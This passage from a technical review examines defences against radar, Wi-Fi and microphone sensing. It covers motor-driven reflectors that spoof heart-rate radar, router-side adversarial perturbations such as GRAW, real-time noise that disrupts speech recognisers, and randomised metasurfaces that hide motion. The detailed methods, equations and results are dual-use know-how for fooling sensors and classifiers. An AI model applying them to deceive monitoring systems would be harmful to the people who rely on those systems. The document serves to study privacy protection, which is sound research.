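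The algorithm has only two parameters, so it lacks the main strength of a digital perturbation, which can align thousands of tiny changes with the signs of a network's weights. But it avoids the problem that ruined many printed patterns, because any solution it finds is a motion that some motor could perform, at least roughly.

The method is white-box, so step 4 requires the operator's model. Step 2 also requires a recording from the operator's radar. In practice, the wearer would have to run the algorithm beforehand on their own recordings, with a copy of the model, and then set the motor to the result.

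### Simulated and worn tests

The team ran the simulation on sleep recordings of two people, divided into 30-second windows that started every five seconds. The recordings came from *Eulerian Phase-based Motion Magnification for High-Fidelity Vital Sign Estimation with Radar* (Oshim, Surti and colleagues, 2022), which placed radars at least a metre from the sleepers and measured the true heart rate with an electrocardiogram. An eight-hour night would give more than 5,700 windows, but neighbouring windows share 25 of their 30 seconds, and they all come from the same person. The simulation can therefore show that the algorithm works on these two people, but it provides little evidence of how much the effect varies from one person to another.

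The simulated motor raised the MAE of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers, from 2.67 to 5.35 bpm. It raised the MAE of a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate, from 3.28 to 9.35 bpm.

With the motor, ResNet-18's average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, had a magnitude of 5.30 bpm. This is almost the same as its MAE, so the motor pushed nearly all the readings in the same direction instead of scattering them.

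Because this result is an average, it fits two different patterns. In one, the motor shifts every reading by about 5 bpm, so a pulse that rises from 60 to 70 appears to rise from 65 to 75. The operator still sees the change and can correct the level after discovering the offset. In the other, the motor holds the reading near the target whatever the heart does, so the same rise might appear as a steady 75, hiding the change completely.

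For the physical test, the researchers mounted a copper-covered reflector on a servo motor, a small motor that turns to whatever angle a controller sets. The wearer had it on one wrist, held near the chest. Copper reflects radio waves strongly, which helps make up for the panel's small size relative to the torso. The radar in the sleep study used frequencies from 3.1 to 4.8 GHz, a bandwidth that lets a radar separate two objects whose distances from it differ by about 9 cm. If the wrist were much farther forward than the chest, such a radar could record the two movements separately.

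Five people wore the device, and a smartwatch measured their true heart rates for reference. The researchers tested three ways of computing heart rate from the radar signal: a simple Fourier method, which picks the strongest frequency in the heartbeat band; ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18; and a convolutional network (CNN) built to Choi and Yoon's design, which uses the waveform and an image of how its frequencies change over time.

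| Method | MAE without motor | MAE with motor | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Fourier method | 2.42 bpm | 8.17 bpm | 5.75 bpm |
| ResNet-50 | 2.93 bpm | 7.23 bpm | 4.30 bpm |
| CNN | 9.24 bpm | 17.56 bpm | 8.32 bpm |

The CNN's 17.56 bpm is the most striking figure, but it is the least informative because the network was a poor heart-rate monitor even without the motor. Its error was 4.78 bpm in Choi and Yoon's own tests, on 15 overnight recordings with a different radar, and nearly twice that here with the motor off. The other two methods worked well without the motor, so their results show its effect better. However, the smartwatch is a weaker reference than an electrocardiogram. American standards allow consumer heart-rate devices an average error of up to 5 bpm, so differences of one or two bpm between methods mean little with five wearers.

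### Two peaks in one spectrum

The Fourier method compares the recovered movement with a series of test rhythms and measures how strongly each is present. A plot of these strengths is called a spectrum, and a regular movement appears in it as a peak. In one sample from the physical test, the true pulse was 86 bpm and the motor was at 98. The spectrum for this sample has peaks at 86 from the heart, 98 from the motor and 60 from breathing.

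The relative size of the first two peaks depends on how far each object moves and how strongly it reflects. Suppose that the chest supplies 90 percent of the echo at that distance and the copper reflector 10 percent. A heartbeat of 0.3 mm then contributes about 0.27 mm to the recovered movement. A motor that moves by 2 mm contributes 0.2 mm, so its peak is smaller, the Fourier method reports 86 bpm, and the wearer has no protection. If the motor moves by 4 mm, it contributes 0.4 mm, and the method reports 98 bpm. The error jumps from zero to 12 bpm as soon as the motor's peak is larger than the heart's.

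The weaker peak remains in the spectrum alongside the stronger one. In 30 seconds the heart beats 43 times and the motor completes 49 cycles. When the method tests for a rhythm of 98 bpm, the heartbeat falls in and out of step with the test rhythm exactly six times, so its contributions cancel and do not affect the motor's peak. At 86 bpm, the motor's contributions cancel in the same way. A window of T seconds can separate two steady rhythms if they differ by about 60/T bpm or more. For 30 seconds that is 2 bpm, and these two differ by 12.

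With a five-second window, the resolution limit is 12 bpm and the two peaks begin to merge, but the operator chooses the window, not the wearer. The wearer could set the motor closer to the true pulse, say to 88 bpm, where a 30-second window would have trouble separating the two, but then the operator's reading would be wrong by only 2 bpm. Any steady false rate far enough from the true pulse to mislead the operator also leaves the true pulse visible as a separate peak.

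The interval between real heartbeats varies, which spreads the heart's peak over neighbouring rates and lowers it. A steady motor keeps a sharp peak, which helps it produce the larger of the two. Even without a motor, fifteen breaths a minute can produce a peak at 60 bpm, because breathing is not a pure sine wave and creates additional rhythms at multiples of its own rate. *UWB Radar-based Heart Rate Monitoring* explains that a filter that removes the main breathing rhythm leaves these multiples in place, and that they can be stronger than the heartbeat. An operator who knows this already has a reason not to trust the largest peak.

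Removing the true peak would require a device that responds to the wearer's body, which the motor in *Anti-Sensing* does not do. DeFusco's *Researchers Demonstrate How Wearable Devices Could Fake Vital Signs* describes an actuator, hidden under clothing, that reproduces another person's recorded chest movements. The wearer's own breathing and movement interfered with the imitation, so the device measures the wearer's chest movements and adjusts its vibrations in real time until the combined motion matches the recording. In tests with eight participants, it fooled millimetre-wave sensing more than 80 percent of the time.

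### Masking, or a weakness of the network?

Masking could explain how the motion in *Anti-Sensing* works. The motor adds a strong rhythm in the heartbeat band, and any method that picks the strongest rhythm will tend to report it. This is a simpler explanation than the one the paper suggests by presenting the motion as an adversarial perturbation, which is that the optimiser has found something the network learned badly.

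The best evidence for masking is that the Fourier method's error rose by 5.75 bpm, more than ResNet-50's. The Fourier method has no learned weights to exploit, and the algorithm could not have optimised against it directly, because the choice of the largest peak jumps between values and gives no useful gradient. If the motor worked mainly through a weakness peculiar to neural networks, the Fourier method's error should have stayed close to its original 2.42 bpm.

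Experiments without neural networks have also produced false vital signs on radar. Han and colleagues report that Rodriguez and colleagues used diodes and phase shifters to forge heartbeat and breathing signals for a Doppler radar. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable reflecting panel to give a 77 GHz radar a false heartbeat, with more than 98 percent accuracy.

The networks themselves may still contribute to the errors. In the simulation, the same kind of motion with the same two sleepers added about 6.1 bpm to the vision transformer's error but only 2.7 to ResNet-18's. The transformer may have had a flaw that the optimiser found, or may just have relied more on the strongest rhythm. Individual outputs would help distinguish these explanations. If the pulse is 86 bpm and the motor runs at 98, an output of 98 means the network tracked the motor, while an output of 75 is the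 network's own error because neither movement has that rate.

Networks can in principle do better than picking the largest peak. Choi and Yoon's network was off by 4.78 bpm when trained on breathing and heart rate together, but by 7.49 bpm when trained on heart rate alone, so it evidently used one rhythm to help interpret the other. However, a network trained on data without motors has had no examples from which to learn to ignore a motor's signal.

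The paper does not show what the optimisation adds, because it reports no control in which the same people wear the same motor at an unoptimised rate. The make-up study had such a control, and one could matter even more here. If a person's pulse is 70 bpm and the motor runs at a rate drawn at random from 50 to 100 bpm, the two rates differ by 13 bpm on average. A motor strong enough that the radar always reports its rate instead of the pulse would therefore cause an average error of 13 bpm without optimisation, well above the 7.23 and 8.17 bpm that the wearers obtained from the two methods that worked properly. Gao and colleagues, who drew their false rates at random and used no target model, measured an error of 21.3 bpm, although they used a different device, a different radar and three false rhythms at once.

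A test with the motor stationary would also be a useful control. Holding an arm and a sheet of copper in front of the chest may weaken the heartbeat's echo even without oscillation, and the reported averages do not separate this effect from the effect of the motion.

If masking explains most of the result, the wearer would not need to know the operator's network. A sufficiently strong motor running at a rate well away from their own pulse would be enough. That would make the device far more practical and the gradient-based algorithm largely unnecessary.

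### Whether an error of 5 to 9 bpm protects anyone

The motor produced average errors of 5.35 to 9.35 bpm in the models other than the CNN. Monitors that had met the standard for consumer devices, which requires an average error of at most 5 bpm and 10 percent, no longer met it. However, an intruder can still learn a good deal from a monitor that fails the standard.

The motor makes a good radar about as inaccurate at measuring heart rate as mediocre ones often are without interference. *UWB Radar-based Heart Rate Monitoring*, by Google researchers, reports an error of 5.4 bpm for a network trained from scratch on ultra-wideband data, and 4.1 bpm after transfer learning. Oshim and colleagues, in the 2022 study that supplied the sleep data, found that a simple Fourier method was off by 7.98 bpm in the sleep laboratory and by 11.65 bpm with volunteers lying in various postures. *Preclinical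 evaluation of noncontact vital signs monitoring using real-time IR-UWB radar* compared radar with an electrocardiogram in 50 cardiology patients. Its limits of agreement, a range meant to contain about 95 percent of the differences, ran from −12.78 to 15.04 bpm. If the differences were normally distributed, the average error was a little under 6 bpm.

The device looks more effective when the radar's error is compared with that of guessing. In Google's ultra-wideband test set of seated adults, about 28 percent of samples were below 60 bpm, 32 percent were in the sixties, 28 percent were in the seventies, and the rest were higher. Guessing 65 bpm every time would have been off by roughly 9 bpm. An operator whose radar is off by 8 bpm therefore learns hardly more about a stranger's resting pulse from a typical single reading than from guessing 65 bpm.

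That argument weakens when the operator watches one person for a long time, because an average error of 8 bpm can conceal many accurate readings. In the earlier example, the pulse is 86 bpm and the motor runs at 98. If the Fourier method is off by 12 bpm whenever it picks the motor's peak and by its usual 2.42 bpm otherwise, it has to pick the motor's peak in only 60 percent of windows to average an error of 8.17 bpm. In the other 40 percent, or 48 of the 120 separate half-minute windows in an hour, the operator measures the pulse about as accurately as without the motor. The operator would not know at first which readings to believe, but readings that cluster around two values would strongly suggest that something other than a heart is moving.

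The employer in Rice University's scenario can monitor breaks without measuring heart rate, and a moving reflector makes it easier to detect that somebody is at the desk. Stress changes the pulse, and that change would still be visible if the motor added a constant offset, unless the radar always read the motor instead of the heartbeat. Even without interference, Google's radar was inaccurate at higher heart rates, with an error of 7.7 bpm for pulses in the eighties and 13.9 bpm for the few samples in the nineties, so an employer with similar equipment could easily misread a stressed worker. More accurate equipment is a greater threat, and an added error of 5 to 9 bpm would matter much more to its operator. A 60 GHz radar in the same study, for example, was off by only 0.85 bpm during sleep. *Anti-Sensing* did not test whether the motor works against such a radar, and an office worker using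 it would have to type with one hand while holding the other near the chest.

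## Disrupting Wi-Fi and speech recognition in real time without knowing the model

A resting pulse changes slowly, so someone wearing a motor can set its rate in advance and leave it running. Movements and words change several times a second, so a person who wants to stop a Wi-Fi receiver from distinguishing walking from sitting, or a microphone from transcribing a conversation, needs a perturbation that works on whatever comes next. The defender does not know the sensor operator's model and must act before the activity or sentence is complete. The gradient step comes too late because it takes the whole recording as its input, and by the time that recording exists, the operator has it too.

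### Surrogates, universal perturbations and forecasts

A defender who cannot see the target model can train a surrogate and hope that perturbations designed for it also fool the target. This works better when the surrogate closely resembles the target. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested such transfer on a task with six activities in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*. Against a convolutional network whose weights they knew, their perturbations produced a chosen wrong answer about 98 percent of the time. The rate fell to 66 percent when the target had been trained on data from different people, and to 49 percent when it had two convolutional layers instead of three. It was 27 percent against an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it, and 20 percent against a transformer. Chance would give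 about 17 percent. These rates understate the disruption because they exclude wrong answers other than the chosen one.

A universal perturbation deals with the time limit. It is a single δ that the designer computes beforehand and applies to every input, by solving

maximise over δ: E over x of [ L(f(x + δ), y) ], with δ inside its budget

where x is a recording, y its correct label and E the average over many recordings. This resembles expectation over transformation, except that the average covers the things people might do or say instead of the angles from which a camera might see them. The defender can start transmitting at any moment. But different recordings pull δ in different directions, and the result is a compromise. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a paper on protecting speech recognisers, describes the bargain as giving up effectiveness on each utterance for scalability. A fixed signal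 also gives the operator something to learn and subtract.

The third approach is to train a network in advance to compute the next piece of the perturbation from the recent past. The network only has to find the perturbation that does the most damage on average, given what the person is likely to do, so it doesn't have to predict what they will do. Suppose the next sound will be either A or B. Perturbation P raises the error rate by 60 points for A and 0 for B, Q by 10 for A and 70 for B, and R by 45 for either. If A and B are equally likely, R is the best choice, since P averages 30 points and Q 40. If the last two seconds of speech make A 80 percent likely, P is best, averaging 48 points. If they make B 80 percent likely, Q is best, averaging 58. If these two situations are equally common, a network that chooses the best perturbation in each raises the error rate by 53 points on average,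 compared with 45 for the best universal perturbation.

### Changing the signal that Wi-Fi receivers measure

Wi-Fi gives the defender an unusually convenient place to intervene, because receivers compute their CSI from a known part of each packet, the long training field. If the field's value in one narrow frequency band is x and the channel multiplies signals by h, the receiver picks up hx, divides by x, and records h. If the router sends αx instead, the receiver still divides by x and records αh. Li and colleagues confirmed this with software-defined radios, whose signals a program can shape freely. A measured amplitude of 1.19 became 2.35 when they doubled the training value and 3.59 when they tripled it.

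The router doesn't alter the data in the packet, but the receiver uses its channel estimate to decode that data, so too large a change makes packets unreadable. Li and colleagues therefore kept α between 0.5 and 3. They optimised one universal set of factors for each wrong answer they wanted, adding recorded background noise during the optimisation so that the factors would work in real transmission. They tested the altered packets in an apartment, in an office and on a balcony, with 35 volunteers in all. The packets made a known activity model give the chosen wrong answer 90.47 percent of the time, and a model that identifies people do so 83.83 percent of the time. Packet loss, already high at 14.24 percent, rose slightly to 16.23 percent.

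In one attack scenario, an intruder installs malicious firmware on a router to make the household's own sensors give false results. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Protection in WiFi Sensing via CSI Fuzzing*, instead proposed altering the training values to protect people's privacy.

Someone who does not control the router could use their own transmitter. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems*, tested one universal perturbation against models for four tasks and reported accuracy losses ranging from 65.2 percent for breathing to 79.6 percent for activity recognition. The receiver then gets the sum of two signals that travel by different paths and arrive slightly out of sync, so Cao and colleagues had to search for perturbations that tolerate the mismatch. A router avoids this problem because its perturbation is already part of the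 packet.

With both approaches, the defender still has to guess about the target model. Shankar and Chakraborty's *Practical Defense Against Adversarial WiFi Sensing* assumes that the defender can see the model's answers but not its weights. Their perturbations reduced the accuracy of a model that locates a receiver among 100 positions from 98 to 17 percent. The median error was about 7 metres, roughly what random guessing would give in a room of 13.5 by 11 metres. However, they edited recorded channel data instead of transmitting anything.

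### How GRAW forecasts a perturbation

*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAW, a system for the more realistic case in which the defender can see neither the model nor its outputs. The defender is the router. The sensor operator controls a device on the home network, such as a laptop, and uses the router's packets to work out what people in the room are doing. "Zero-knowledge" means that GRAW needs no information about the operator's model, including when it starts reading, how often it samples or how many seconds of data it examines at a time.

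GRAW starts offline with a surrogate, an LSTM that reads sequences in both directions. Kim and colleagues trained it on labelled recordings of people performing the activities, and it recognised them with an average accuracy of 93 percent. For each recording H with correct label z, they then took one gradient step on the surrogate f′:

Ĥ = H + α∇L(f′(H), z)

The added term is the reference perturbation, and α sets its size. The step uses the gradient itself, whereas the fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient's signs. The reference perturbation can't be used live because computing it requires the complete activity. It also concentrates its power on the moments that most affect the surrogate's output, so a target whose input starts a second later may miss them.

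The router therefore trains a second network, the policy, to imitate the references using only the last five channel measurements, which cover a tenth of a second at 50 measurements a second. From these, the policy outputs the next piece of perturbation. GRAW trains it with generative adversarial imitation learning. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the policy's pairs of measurement and perturbation from the reference pairs, while the policy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator cannot distinguish. Behavioural cloning, in which the network learns to reproduce each reference value from the measurements before it, would be the simplest method, but networks trained this way often do badly in surroundings that differ from their training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning would need a reward after each attempt, namely the fall in the target's accuracy, which the router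 never observes.

The router also needs an estimate of the channel the receiver is about to measure. It can get one by measuring a packet from the laptop, because a radio channel is the same in both directions. The estimate stays accurate only while the room is nearly still. Kim and colleagues put that time at 20 milliseconds for a person walking at 1.5 metres a second and a 5 GHz signal. The policy takes 0.6 milliseconds to produce its output.

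### Several antennas, one training signal

The policy proposes a separate change for each of the receiver's antennas, but they all listen to the same training signal. Let h be the list of channel values at the receiving antennas, a the list of changes the policy wants, and b the amount the router adds to the training value x. The receiver records

h(x + b)/x = h + h·b/x

so the router needs h·b/x to equal a. With one antenna the solution is b = xa/h. With two or more, the router has one number to choose and several equations to satisfy, and usually no exact solution exists. It can still come as close as possible. Writing c for b/x, the squared error is

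E(c) = Σ (h_k·c − a_k)²

with the sum running over the antennas k. Setting the derivative 2Σ h_k(h_k·c − a_k) to zero gives c = Σh_k·a_k / Σh_k², and hence

b = x · (h·a)/‖h‖²

where h·a is the dot product of the two lists. Geometrically, the router projects the change it wants onto the direction of h.

Suppose two antennas have h = (2, 1) and the policy calls for adding 0.5 at the first and nothing at the second. Then c = (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/(4 + 1) = 0.2, and the receiver records changes of 0.4 and 0.2. If the policy calls for (0.5, −1), the dot product is zero and the router can do nothing useful. Kim and colleagues compared the projection with a hypothetical router that could send each antenna its own training signal. The projection needed less than 1.9 decibels (dB) more perturbation than the hypothetical router to halve the target's accuracy.

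Under this formula, the router multiplies the channel at every receiving antenna by the same factor, 1 + c, so the ratio between two antennas does not change. In the example, the channel values go from (2, 1) to (2.4, 1.2), and the first is still twice the second. An operator who feeds the model this ratio would therefore cancel the perturbation, apart from noise, while movement that affects the antennas differently would still change the ratio. None of the classifiers that Kim and colleagues tested takes the ratio as its input.

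In the last step, power control, the router multiplies each new piece of perturbation by γ‖x‖/‖b‖, where γ is the permitted ratio of perturbation to training signal, and ‖x‖ and ‖b‖ are the norms of the training signal and the unscaled perturbation so far. If the unscaled perturbation has averaged 0.8 of the training signal and the limit is 0.6, the router multiplies the next piece by 0.75. This calculation can't account for the strength of later pieces, but the policy's output is fairly even over time, so the result differed from the intended scaling by less than 5 percent on average.

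### What GRAW achieved

Kim and colleagues measure success by the share of the target's accuracy that the perturbation removes. If A₀ is the accuracy without the perturbation and A the accuracy with it, then

attack success ratio = (A₀ − A)/A₀

A fall from 90 to 45 percent accuracy is a ratio of 50 percent. Reducing a model with 90 percent accuracy to guessing among six activities takes a ratio of about 81 percent. The perturbation-to-signal ratio measures the average size of |b| relative to |x|, in decibels. By the usual convention for amplitudes, −4 dB means that the perturbation is 63 percent as large as the training signal. This is not subtle, but people don't perceive training signals, and the household only needs its data to get through.

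The tests used two public datasets, one with six people recorded over eight days and another with 30 people in three environments, one of which had no direct path between transmitter and receiver. Kim and colleagues added 1,440 recordings of their own, of six volunteers doing five activities. The seven target models included LSTMs, convolutional networks, a transformer and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. GRAW was the only router-side method that reduced all seven to the level of guessing. On the first public dataset, it reached a success ratio of 80 percent with 11 dB less perturbation than the next best router-side method.

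One competitor was the 2024 method of Li and colleagues. Kim and colleagues adapted it to several antennas and aligned it with the target's reading window, an advantage GRAW did not have. It nearly matched GRAW on one model but did much worse on others, which fits the poor transfer that Li and colleagues had measured. The choice of imitation method also mattered. When trained on data from rooms without a direct path and tested in rooms with one, GRAW reached a 75 percent success ratio at −3 dB, while behavioural cloning needed +3 dB to reach the same ratio.

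For the live test, the team ran GRAW on software-defined radios with two antennas at each end. At −4 dB, the success ratio was over 50 percent and 99.7 percent of packets arrived intact, compared with 96.3 percent at −3 dB. About 3 bits in 10,000 were wrong at −4 dB, but the errors were concentrated in a few packets whose channel estimate was badly off. If the errors had been spread evenly, only about 9 percent of the 8,000-bit packets would have survived.

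A success ratio of 50 percent still leaves the operator with considerable information. A model that started at 90 percent accuracy would be right 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing among five activities. At −2 dB, GRAW reduced the live target's accuracy to the level of guessing, but packets are then reliable only if both antennas carry the same data, which gives up the extra speed of sending two streams. Accuracy also varied widely between activities, which the averages do not show. At −3 dB, one model almost never recognised a fall but still often recognised running.

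### What GRAW still needs

The router doesn't need to know the target model, but it does need labelled recordings of the activities it is supposed to hide, so somebody has to walk, sit and lie down in front of it and label each recording. It also needs access to its own training signal, which the makers of ordinary Wi-Fi chips do not allow, even with open-source firmware. Kim and colleagues expect chip and router manufacturers to build the function in. Because strong perturbation degrades the connection, they recommend switching the perturbation on only when needed, but they concede that a router cannot currently detect activity recognition running on somebody's laptop. An operator who brings a separate transmitter would not depend on the router's packets.

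GRAW had mixed results against defended models. It outperformed behavioural cloning and the 2024 method when the target had trained on both clean and perturbed examples. It lost much more of its effect when the operator applied principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few patterns that explain most of the variation in the data and discards the rest. Behavioural cloning did best in that test. Both tests used only one target model and one dataset, but Han and colleagues list PCA among the common steps for cleaning radio data, so an operator may weaken GRAW without knowing about it.

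### Forecasting a sound that disrupts transcription

The idea of forecasting the perturbation came to speech earlier. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, trained a network that listens to the last two seconds of a conversation and produces half a second of sound, which a loudspeaker plays half a second later. They judged that forecasting the speech itself was infeasible, so they trained the network g directly on the damage it would cause:

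maximise over g: E of [ L(f(x_t + g(x_{t−r−δ})), y_t) ]

In this formula, f is the speech recogniser, x_t is the speech up to time t, and y_t is its correct transcript. The network g receives only speech that ended r + δ seconds earlier, where r is the length of the sound it produces and δ is the delay for computing and playing that sound. The sound's amplitude could not exceed 0.008 of the speech's peak, a level Chiquier and colleagues compare to a quiet air conditioner.

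The usual measure is word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number actually spoken. On DeepSpeech, the recogniser used in training, the sound raised it from 11.3 to 80.2 percent, while white noise at the same amplitude raised it only to 12.8 percent. People who transcribed the recordings made 4 percent more errors with the sound than without it. When the sound computed for one speaker was played over another's speech, the error rate was only 35.0 percent, so most of the effect came from matching the particular speech, and the rest would have worked on any speaker. Short, common words such as "the" were the hardest to disrupt.

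The perturbations were much less effective against Wav2Vec2, a newer recogniser that the network had not trained against, raising its error rate from 3.8 to 28.0 percent. White noise at about twelve times the amplitude raised it to 70.3 percent, so a defender who doesn't know the recogniser and doesn't mind a noisy room may do better with noise. The error rate was still 47.0 percent when the operator added a noise-removal network and 52.5 percent when the operator trained DeepSpeech on perturbed speech, but Chiquier and colleagues had first retrained their own network against each countermeasure. They also played the sound in two real rooms and showed examples of garbled transcripts, but didn't report an overall error rate for these tests.

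### Later speech recognisers

Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, and the 2021 method has not kept up. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, rebuilt it and trained it against a large version of Wav2Vec2 that gets only 2 percent of words wrong. They compared it with a universal perturbation and with a new method, in which a language model reads the transcript so far and suggests the next few words. A generator network combines this text with the sound of the speech. In another version, the same generator works without the text. Each perturbation covers three seconds of a recording and has a hundredth of the speech's energy. Xie and colleagues tested each method after one, two, three and four seconds of listening, and the averages over these four settings are as follows:

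| Delay before the perturbation starts | Generator with language model | Same generator without text | Universal perturbation | Rebuilt 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% | 13.8% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.2% | 17.1% | 13.9% | 5.0% |
| 1 second | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.2% | 6.4% |

The best single result was an error rate of 35.6 percent, after one second of listening and with no delay. A real device would have a delay, because the system takes 0.6 seconds on average to produce its output. With a delay of half a second or a second, the language model raises the error rate by only two or three points. This is little more than the scatter in the table, where the generator without text did better with half a second's delay than with none. It is also doubtful that the gain comes from predicting the right words, because when Xie and colleagues replaced the forecast with the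 recogniser's own transcript of the coming three seconds, the error rate was lower in every test without a delay.

Listening is harder for speech than for Wi-Fi. GRAW can keep measuring clean packets from the laptop while it alters its own, but a loudspeaker's sound also reaches the defender's microphone and keeps it from picking up the speech clearly.

Transfer depended strongly on the type of recogniser. Perturbations trained on Wav2Vec2 raised the error rate of HuBERT, which has a similar design, to as much as 19 percent. Against Whisper-small, a version of OpenAI's recogniser, four variants left the error rate within about 1.5 points of its normal 4 percent. One reason Xie and colleagues give for the failure is that Whisper writes its transcript word by word and can use context to repair a damaged sound. They did not play any of these sounds in a room.

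An unknown model is less of an obstacle if most operators choose from a few public ones. Whisper's weights, for example, are public, so a defender who expects an operator to use it can train against it directly. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong and Shen, 2025) notes earlier work in which a universal snippet of sound made Whisper end its transcript too early. *DUAP* (2026) uses Whisper-small as the surrogate for a universal perturbation and tests the perturbation on commercial recognisers.

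The strongest results against commercial services come from systems that replace the speaker's voice instead of adding a sound to it. AudioShield, which Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, is software for calls. It converts speech into a compressed code, adds a universal perturbation to the code and synthesises a new voice signal. The calling app receives this signal instead of the microphone's. Jin and colleagues optimised the perturbation on DeepSpeech2, an old recogniser, and counted an attack as successful when at least half the characters in a transcript were wrong. It succeeded on 91 percent of recordings with Google's service, 78 percent with Amazon's and 85 percent with Whisper-large-v3. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) also resynthesises speech, and its perturbations transferred from Whisper-small to larger and smaller Whisper models and to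 HuBERT and Wav2Vec2.

Resynthesis probably transfers better because it can change far more of the signal than a faint added sound can, while keeping the words intelligible. But it protects only speech that passes through the defender's software. AudioShield succeeded 69 percent of the time in a test where a loudspeaker played its output to voice assistants, but the assistants never picked up the speaker's natural voice. A microphone hidden in a room picks up that voice directly, and the people talking can only add sound to it.

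## Reflecting surfaces that hide or imitate movement

GRAW requires the defender to control the router's training signal, which the makers of ordinary Wi-Fi chips do not allow. A metasurface needs no help from the router because it changes the radio channel itself. It is a flat panel of many small reflectors, called elements, which a controller can switch electronically. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments*, distinguish passive panels, which only reflect incoming waves, from active ones, which also amplify them. They note that large-scale commercial deployment remains limited, so nearly all the evidence on privacy comes from prototypes.

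### How a surface changes the channel

To the static part of a Wi-Fi channel and the part due to the event being sensed, a metasurface adds a third, which its owner can control:

H = H_static + H_event + H_meta(c)

The list c holds the setting of each of the panel's L elements. A wave travels from the transmitter to element l, reflects and travels on to the receiver, so each element's contribution is a product of three numbers:

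H_meta(c) = Σ h_l · c_l · g_l

Here h_l describes the path to the element, g_l the path from the element to the receiver, and c_l the reflection. Many panels offer only two phase shifts, 0° and 180°, which correspond to c_l = +1 and c_l = −1, so the controller can reverse an element's contribution but cannot change its size.

The best state for one element depends on the states of the others. Suppose the rest of the channel is 4 and three elements contribute 3, 2 and 1. With all three at 0°, the channel is 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. With the first two at 180°, it is 4 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 0, and no signal gets through. Switching the third element to 180° as well gives −2, so some signal gets through again. But if only the first element is at 180°, switching the third weakens the signal from 4 to 2.

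Three elements have 2³ = 8 settings, few enough for a computer to try them all, but a panel with 256 elements has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, which is too many to try. Real contributions also differ in phase, so they add up like arrows pointing in different directions. The designer does not know these contributions in advance because they depend on the walls and cabinets in the room. The usual method is iterative search, in which the controller changes some elements, measures the channel and keeps the change if it helped. In the example, a search that starts from 10 and flips one element at a time reaches 4, then 0, then rejects the third flip.

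A learned model can replace much of this search. Because the channel is a sum, it has only L + 1 unknowns, one for each of the panel's L elements and one for everything else. For a 256-element panel, 257 suitable measurements of strength and phase are in principle enough to estimate them all, and the model can then predict the effect of untried settings. *The Battle of Metasurfaces* (Staat, Paar and Kumar, 2025) included linear regression, a simple model of this kind, among the methods it compared. Both the search and the model require measurements from the receiver that the panel is meant to affect, which a defender facing a hidden eavesdropper does not have.

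### Hiding motion with random reflections

Staat, Mulzer and colleagues (2021), in *IRShield*, dealt with this problem by changing the panel at random. They aimed to stop an attack from *Et Tu Alexa?* (2018), in which someone outside a building records the Wi-Fi packets of a device inside and uses them to detect movement. The eavesdropper does not need to decrypt anything. They take the strength of the CSI from each packet, compute its standard deviation over the past second and average the result over all antenna pairs and frequency bands. Call this average σ. The software reports motion whenever σ exceeds

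u = median(σ_ref) + 11 · MAD(σ_ref)

where σ_ref comes from a long reference recording, during which the eavesdropper assumes that the room is mostly still. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the readings from their median. If the quiet readings have a median of 1 and a MAD of 0.05, the threshold is 1.55. If a panel raises these values to 3 and 0.5, the threshold becomes 8.5, and someone whose walking pushes σ to 5 goes unnoticed.

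The IRShield algorithm alternates between flipping a random 5 percent of the panel's elements (13 of the prototype's 256) and inverting all of them. The controller can change the panel 20 times a second, but each time it leaves the panel unchanged with a probability of 0.6, so the panel changes about eight times a second.

Inverting every element turns H_meta into −H_meta. If the rest of the channel is 10 and the panel adds 1 in phase with it, the strength alternates between 11 and 9. If the panel's contribution is a quarter of a cycle out of phase, inverting it leaves the strength at about 10.05. The random flips gradually move the channel between these two cases, so the fluctuations grow and shrink over time, as they do when a person walks around. The random pauses add quiet periods, which increase the MAD and raise the eavesdropper's threshold further.

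Staat, Mulzer and colleagues tested the panel, which measures 43 by 35 cm, in an office of about 7.5 by 5.5 metres. They placed it 30 cm from a Wi-Fi router that sent about 70 packets a second. A second router outside the room served as the eavesdropper, and both had three antennas. The eavesdropper got a three-minute reference recording with nobody moving, which is better than a real one could expect. To map where motion was detectable, the team put a rotating aluminium sheet, 50 cm square, at 20 positions in the room. The detection rates, averaged over the 20 positions, are as follows:

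| Placement | No panel, original threshold | Panel on, original threshold | Panel on, lowest threshold without false alarms | Panel on, threshold with 2 to 4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router 1, eavesdropper A | 35% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| Router 1, eavesdropper B | 76% | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Router 2, eavesdropper A | 78% | 0% | 28% | 41% |
| Router 2, eavesdropper B | 100% | 5% | 39% | 55% |

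The paper's main result, detection of 5 percent or less (second column of figures), holds for an eavesdropper who keeps to the published threshold rule. One who suspects a panel can lower the threshold and detect much more of the motion, especially with router 2, whose direct path to the eavesdropper crosses more of the room. The panel still helps, since without it a threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms detected motion 64 to 100 percent of the time.

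The protection also fails in some places, which the averages do not show. With router 2 and a lowered threshold, the eavesdropper still reliably detected motion on the direct path and right beside the router. A person who steps into the direct path blocks the strongest part of the signal, and a passive panel of this size cannot produce a change as large. Random settings also make the panel's reflection much weaker than it could be. If each element contributes a reflection of amplitude a, 256 reflections with random phases add up to only about √256 × a = 16a. A setting tuned to one receiver could reach about 163a with two phases per element, but the defender does not know where the eavesdropper's receiver is.

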